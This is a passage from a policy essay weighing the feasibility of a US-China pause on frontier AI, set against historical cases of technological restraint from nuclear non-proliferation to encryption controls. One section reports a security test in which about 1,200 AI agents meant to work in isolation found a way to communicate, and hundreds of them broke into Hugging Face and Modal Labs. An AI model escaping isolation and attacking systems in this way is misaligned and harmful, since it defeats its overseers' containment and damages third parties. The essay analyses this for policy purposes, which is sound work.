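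Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

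All of this is close to the first and easiest kind of agreement on Amodei's list. It could still help with a later pause. IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying each other's compliance, without either having to promise to use them.

China's economic plans are less of an obstacle to a pause than they seem. The government wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030 and supports the industry with hundreds of billions in state-led funds. A pause would leave existing models in use, so China could still pursue the 2030 target. But it would have to give up hope of overtaking the United States at the frontier, and Washington would have to offer something in return, perhaps chips for inference.

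Amodei's plan also calls for cooperation among democracies. Gomez objects that in practice "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide how fast everyone could advance. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers coordination between so many companies and countries "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests that governments could slow AI without an agreement by making companies liable for harm and limiting the electricity and water that data centres can use.

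### Voters and investors

Americans favour much more restraint on AI than US policy imposes. According to Wiblin, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He does not give the polls' wording, dates or samples, so the figures are better evidence of a general mood than of support for any specific policy.

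People who want safety rules do not necessarily want a pause. Support remains high in the second figure, which allows for slower development, but that figure does not show how many people would still agree if they expected China to continue or their savings to lose value. AI was also not among the top three issues in the November election, though Wiblin thinks it may have been fourth or fifth.

Voters also have complaints that a pause would not resolve. According to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, Democrats won in Nevada, Texas and Ohio with campaigns that opposed new data centres and promised closer regulation of AI, and many voters worried about jobs. During a pause, companies could still replace workers with existing models and build data centres to run them.

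After the election, global share prices fell to their lowest level in 18 months, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI. Trump blamed Democrats for the fall in people's retirement savings. If the prospect of regulation helped cause this fall, a government that announced a pause would have to expect a larger one. The millions of people with pensions invested in AI companies have a direct interest in continued growth, whatever they tell pollsters about its pace, and so do state governments that expect money from data centres. Trump calls the centres "GOLD" and says only foolish leaders would turn them away.

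### Whether an incident would change minds

Many people on both sides of the debate think only a shock could change the politics. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. Wiblin expects that only an event at least as shocking as those of 2026 would win over Trump or a veto-proof majority. His examples are an attack on critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, and a pandemic caused by AI.

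The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during a security test in July, but they found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

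The people closest to the technology reacted most strongly. Axios reported that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI briefly stopped its own training. The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. In Congress, the attack prompted Lieu and Moran's bill, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced theirs. Trump signed the voluntary accord about ten weeks after the disclosure. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills, and neither government had moved towards a pause.

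The Hugging Face attack was frightening but did almost no harm, and it still led to promises and draft laws. Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation had a comparable influence on Congress, which suggests that a credible insider can matter as much as an attack. Neither event changed the president's view of the race with China. The government took its most forceful action of the year before the attack, when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. Officials justified the suspension by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model. An incident that makes AI look like a powerful weapon could therefore lead to tighter controls on foreigners and faster development at home.

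The cause of an incident also has to be clear. Zvi describes a rise in computer failures in November that companies blamed on overloaded systems or hurried security updates, while denying any cyberattack. Events like these are easy to explain away. A pause would also require the United States and China to draw the same lesson from an incident, and each might suspect the other of causing or exaggerating it. The new warning channel could reduce that suspicion if both sides use it honestly.

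Even if an incident persuaded everyone to support a pause, it might come too late for the pause to address its cause, because a pause prevents stronger models but does not recall existing ones. Wiblin guesses that in such a crisis the better-informed groups would rally around a simple public message, such as "ban superintelligence". He also expects the typical legislator in the debate to know much less about AI than those who work on it now, so he wants people to draft good laws in advance. IFP is more doubtful about slowing down but also wants preparation, because it fears that a frightened government would otherwise choose badly designed or draconian measures.

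## Earlier attempts to hold back a technology

A common reply to any proposal for a pause is that nobody can stop a useful technology. As a universal rule this is false. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, and only three gene-edited children are known to exist, although many laboratories have the tools to make more. Other attempts at restraint collapsed within a decade. Five questions help to explain the difference:

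1. How valuable was the technology to those who gave it up?
2. How many actors could build it?
3. Could others see violations?
4. Did the cost of entry fall during the restraint?
5. Did the restraint survive that fall?

The last two bear most directly on AI, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

### Nuclear weapons and the cheap centrifuge

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons (quoted in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Nightmare Averted*). Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that the cost of a weapon might then fall by a factor of two to five. Of the eight, China,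 India, Israel and South Africa eventually built nuclear weapons, while Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never did. Pakistan and North Korea, which McNamara did not list, also built them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines nuclear powers as only those states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

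How much a country gave up by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on its enemies and allies. McNamara estimated that Canada could test a bomb within one or two years but rated its motivation "very low". Australian officials were confident they could build a weapon at short notice, and their prime minister did not want to give up that option for 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. West Germany remained undecided for months after the negotiations ended, despite special American guarantees. Both countries joined in the 1970s.

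The cost of entry then fell much further than McNamara had expected. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of one rare isotope, and separating it once took enormous factories. The gas centrifuge of the 1960s separates it by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), enrichment once used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. With centrifuges, he says, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fitted into a school cafeteria, ran on a single diesel generator and made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

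American officials foresaw the spread of gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a contractor's report from about half a century earlier, which concluded that a small secret plant would not be very difficult to build. In 1960 the government tried to make centrifuge research secret again. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) explains that foreigners working abroad had already made the key advances by then, so the secrecy restricted American scientists but left Europeans free to continue.

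Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret plant is extremely hard to detect. In his history of centrifuge programmes, he found 14 countries that had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, when there should be dozens if easy access to the technology always ended restraint. Russia and the United States hold 90% of the warheads, according to an estimate cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

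### The A. Q. Khan network

Know-how did spread, a great deal of it through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that he joined a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco in 1972 and visited its centrifuge plant within a week, without clearance. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs, which he was supposed to translate. He left for Pakistan a year later with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978.

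Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work, and American officials later twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the monitoring could continue. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 after learning of the enrichment plant. But then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and no meaningful sanctions followed. American intelligence agencies had warned in 1966 that the superpowers "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority over other policy objectives". Similarly, governments could decline to act against a hidden data centre, even after inspectors find it, if its owner is a useful ally.

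Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, and also received a weapon design. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities removed a shipment of components from a German-owned freighter in the port of Taranto. Libya renounced its programme two months later.

How much Khan's customers gained is still disputed. Much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates because the country lacked people who could use it, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). Iran had the engineers, and it has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. The comparison with AI therefore fits training methods better than model weights. A stolen training method is of little use without chips and skilled staff, much as Libya's centrifuges were of little use without engineers. A model's weights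 are closer to a finished enrichment plant.

### Counting missiles

The NPT mainly restrains countries that do not have the bomb. A pause between the United States and China would have more in common with the START agreements, in which two rivals restricted weapons that both already had. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) lists how the two sides checked compliance. Each could make 18 inspections a year, every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and neither side could interfere with the other's satellites. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

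Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine among other things. Its last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A limit can apparently last a few years without inspections, though each side had to rely on intelligence to judge whether the other was telling the truth.

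The treaty expired in February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that both sides then agreed that new talks should begin quickly. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining about the delay in late September. One obstacle is that Washington wants China to take part, but China refuses while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. An AI developer that is behind its rivals has the same reason to reject a freeze.

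Negotiating the first START treaty took nine years, from 1982 to 1991. If training methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. New START took about a year to negotiate, partly because negotiators could adapt the first treaty's verification rules, which NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes as the new treaty's basis. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want an agreement. With that preparation, Baker expects the foreseeable problems of checking large chip clusters to be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed.

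Arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Inspectors can count chips as they count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will prove harmful.

### Did the treaty or the alliances do the work?

Sceptics give the NPT little credit. The Washington Free Beacon article against pausing AI counts four countries that have acquired the bomb since the treaty and argues that American power did far more to limit the number. On this view, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. Israel built its own when that support was uncertain, and many South Koreans now want theirs for the same reason.

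The count is slightly unfair, because Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan never joined. Of the countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has since tested a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal first. But this doesn't prove that the treaty restrained the rest, since governments determined to have the bomb had good reason not to sign.

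Optimists cite Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. Nye (2024) contrasts today's nine nuclear states with the two dozen that Kennedy predicted, and concludes that non-proliferation works when governments give it priority. But Kennedy was describing what might happen, so the whole difference can't be credited to policy. American intelligence agencies made a more restrained assessment in June 1963, judging that eight countries besides France could afford a nuclear force within a decade and that probably only China had started a weapons programme.

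Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that most countries with centrifuges had stopped short of building weapons for two reasons. They valued good economic and security relations with the United States more than a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had helped to make forgoing nuclear weapons part of being a respectable country. Alliances can't explain every case. Egypt was not an American ally when it gave up its nuclear ambitions after the 1967 war and signed the treaty, hoping that Israel would follow. South Africa was isolated when it ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled its six bombs.

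The treaty's inspections have a mixed record. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to those inspectors had seen. In 1992 the agency caught North Korea understating its plutonium production, but North Korea continued its programme. Members have since given the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Finding such sites is also the weakest part of the plans for monitoring chips.

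The nuclear nonproliferation treaty is under strain. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row (Associated Press, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Iran, a member, had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in 2025, and President Trump had justified a second war as necessary to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Restraint has lasted through half a century of falling enrichment costs, but partly because of threats and air strikes, which would be far more dangerous to use against China.

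### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. He gave up little by doing so, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons worldwide, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

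Soviet leaders valued the weapons more highly than Nixon did. Around the time the convention came into force, they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed the scale of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. In 1994 a study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked directly downwind of the military site.

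The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, violated it from the beginning, for well over a decade, without anyone proving it. The United States thought the weapons were of little use, but that did not restrain a rival that disagreed. The same problem arises when two governments disagree about the danger of AI. Advocates of a pause hope that someone in a large secret project will talk, but even with the large Soviet workforce, it took about 15 years for someone senior enough to do so.

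Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching violators. Meanwhile, building a pathogen became much cheaper. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Skill remains an obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993 it used a harmless vaccine strain.

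No government admits to having biological weapons today, though the US State Department has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. The ban has survived as a norm, but it is much harder to establish whether every country complies with it.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended on purpose

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and cause cancer. The request was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

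Compliance was easier than it would be in AI. The techniques were new, and relatively few laboratories could use them. Most of the researchers depended on public grants and on publishing their results, which a violator would have had to hide. Most of the commercial value was still to come, although Stanford filed for a patent on the basic method that November, during the moratorium.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers would use sealed laboratories for the more dangerous experiments, and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules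 in June 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. Also in 1978, the new company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* places the recombinant DNA moratorium among those that were soon lifted rather than made permanent. It is a poor example of a technology escaping control, because the same community that imposed the pause decided to end it. It is also weak evidence that a long pause could hold, since nobody had to resist a cheap and profitable technology for years. Berg's colleagues had a specific question and found a workable answer within months. Researchers have no comparable way to contain an AI system much more capable than people.

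Homeland Security Newswire also cites Asilomar in its article on the AI slowdown, but adds that "commercial rivals rarely hold back" even if scientific rivals can. The timing of Asilomar supports this, since biologists agreed to stop before there was an industry whose investors could object.

### Human germline editing: cheap tools and little demand

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on to its own children. After 2012, a method called CRISPR made it much easier. The materials are cheap, and many laboratories and fertility clinics have the equipment. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before they had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

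He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, edited human embryos anyway in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born the following year. He had confided in several foreign scientists beforehand, and none of them made it public. The experiment became public only after the twins were born, when a journalist found the trial's registration and He posted his own announcement. Colleagues condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court found that he and his associates had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison.

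The prohibition is broad but does not rest on a single treaty. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted them. Nobody has announced another such birth since. Restraint has held even though entering the field is very cheap, and low demand explains much of this. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. A few American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so restraint may be harder to maintain if parents come to want more than embryo testing can offer.

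A ban with one known violator in more than a decade is a success when the violation affects three children, but a ban with the same record would have failed in its sixth year if the technology could cause a catastrophe in one attempt.

### Encryption: software that crossed borders

Encryption turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read. American law long treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Intelligence agencies could break such keys, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours with a few hundred university computers.

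The US government was trying to contain knowledge of encryption that had been public since the 1970s. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict printed matter, and people overseas scanned it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

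Demand for strong encryption was also growing quickly, because banks and online shops needed it. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors not bound by US export controls. One federal court also treated source code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

The export controls had given the government some of what it wanted by slowing the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, though anyone determined to have it could download it. For most of a decade, many people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption because that was the version they could easily get. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which by then were cheap to break.

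### Why restraint sometimes survives cheap entry

| Case | Value to those giving it up | Who could build it | Could others see violations? | Did entry get cheaper? | Did the restraint survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High for threatened states, lower for protected ones | A few states at first, dozens now | Tests and missiles yes, small centrifuge plants rarely | Yes, greatly | Mostly |
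| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | Many states | Rarely | Yes, greatly | As a norm, despite large-scale cheating |
| Recombinant DNA | High for science, not yet for business | Relatively few laboratories | Mostly, through publications | Little during the pause itself | Scientists ended it themselves |
| Germline editing | Low so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Usually only after a birth | Yes, mostly before the bans faced a test | So far, with one known violator |
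| Encryption | High | Any good programmer | Hardly ever | It was already cheap | No |

Low costs make it possible to violate restrictions on a technology, but whether many people do so depends on what they expect to gain. Encryption and germline editing were both cheap, yet only the restrictions on encryption failed. Millions of people wanted encryption and companies could sell it, while hardly anyone needed an edited embryo. Similarly, the countries that built nuclear weapons despite the treaty were mostly those with the strongest reasons to want them.

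Opposition and cost can also hold a technology back without a treaty. American nuclear power capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules and new plants became very expensive. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Estimates of its cost start at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford, but none has tried it at scale. Public opposition stopped Harvard researchers from carrying out a test flight in Sweden in 2021, and the university abandoned the project three years later.

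These restraints can last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended the operation of its older reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete withdrawal from nuclear power. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written in 2023, estimates a 10 to 50% chance that laws will cause an open-ended delay of more than a decade in the spread of advanced AI. One reason is that no known test could prove a new system safe, so a temporary pause might continue by default. The essay argues that this would be harmful, and that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state once training became cheap.

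### Cases that nobody remembers

Any list of past attempts to hold back a technology is a biased sample that probably leaves out many successes. People remember technologies that spread despite opposition because they still use them. If a government considers a weapon and quietly drops the idea, there may be no product and no public record.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overstate how well restraint has worked. Many technologies disappear because they are expensive or don't work well, and a historian may credit a ban when the technology would have been abandoned anyway. Nuclear power is a difficult case because regulation caused only part of its cost. Secret violations also make restraint look more successful than it is. Anyone drawing up the table in 1988 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a clear success, because the full scale of the Soviet Union's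 secret weapons program was not yet publicly known.

Five cases therefore can't show how often restraint works, but they refute the claim that it never does, and they suggest what to look for. They also differ from AI in important ways. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies develop AI, and that people do not yet universally regard AI as dangerous. He also cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Sales and share values are not directly comparable, but the difference in scale is clear. Industry also had substitutes for the chemicals, which made the agreement much easier to accept.

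### The five questions for frontier training

Stronger models would be more valuable than anything governments or scientists gave up in these cases, except possibly nuclear weapons for a threatened state. This is the comparison least favourable to a pause. However, existing models would stay in use, so the world would forgo only improvements. Scher also points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger its owner too. A government that believes this has much less to give up, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that rivals can judge the same danger very differently.

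Only a handful of companies and states have enough chips to build a frontier model, and making those chips requires machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Far more countries could build a uranium centrifuge plant today, and they would not depend on a single company for the machinery.

Violations would be fairly easy to detect now. A data centre large enough for frontier training is easier to find than a centrifuge plant or a germ laboratory, though checking what a declared data centre is doing is harder than counting missiles. The nuclear record suggests that governments will sometimes detect a violation and ignore it.

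The cost of reaching a given AI capability would fall much faster than the cost of building a nuclear weapon. McNamara expected the cost of a bomb to fall at most fivefold over roughly a decade. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls fivefold in about 18 months. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives of any kind, so its members never had to rewrite the ban when centrifuges became cheap. A treaty that limited training compute would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, and members might resist each reduction.

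No precedent shows that restraint would survive such a fall in training costs. Past restraint lasted when the technology offered little to most of those who could build it, or when they got something in return, such as protection or civilian reactors. As long as frontier training needs huge clusters, a pause would resemble the START treaties, with few parties and large objects to count. If a few thousand chips became enough, a pause would be more like the attempt to control centrifuges, and would depend heavily on whether governments and companies still wanted to break the rules.

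### The five questions for released models

Companies, universities and individuals already benefit from open-weight models, so a ban would take away something they value. Far more people could violate a ban on running models than a ban on training them, because running a model takes so few chips. Outsiders would rarely notice a private copy. The cost of entry is already low and still falling.

Encryption is the closest precedent, and it is a discouraging one. Like PGP, a published model is a file that people can copy across any border, and demand for it is commercial as well as political. American controls on encryption delayed its everyday use abroad, so a government might similarly keep a banned model out of mainstream products by acting against the companies that host it. It could also punish people who do harm with a private copy, as China punished He Jiankui after the children were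 born. Neither measure would stop a determined user who already has the file.
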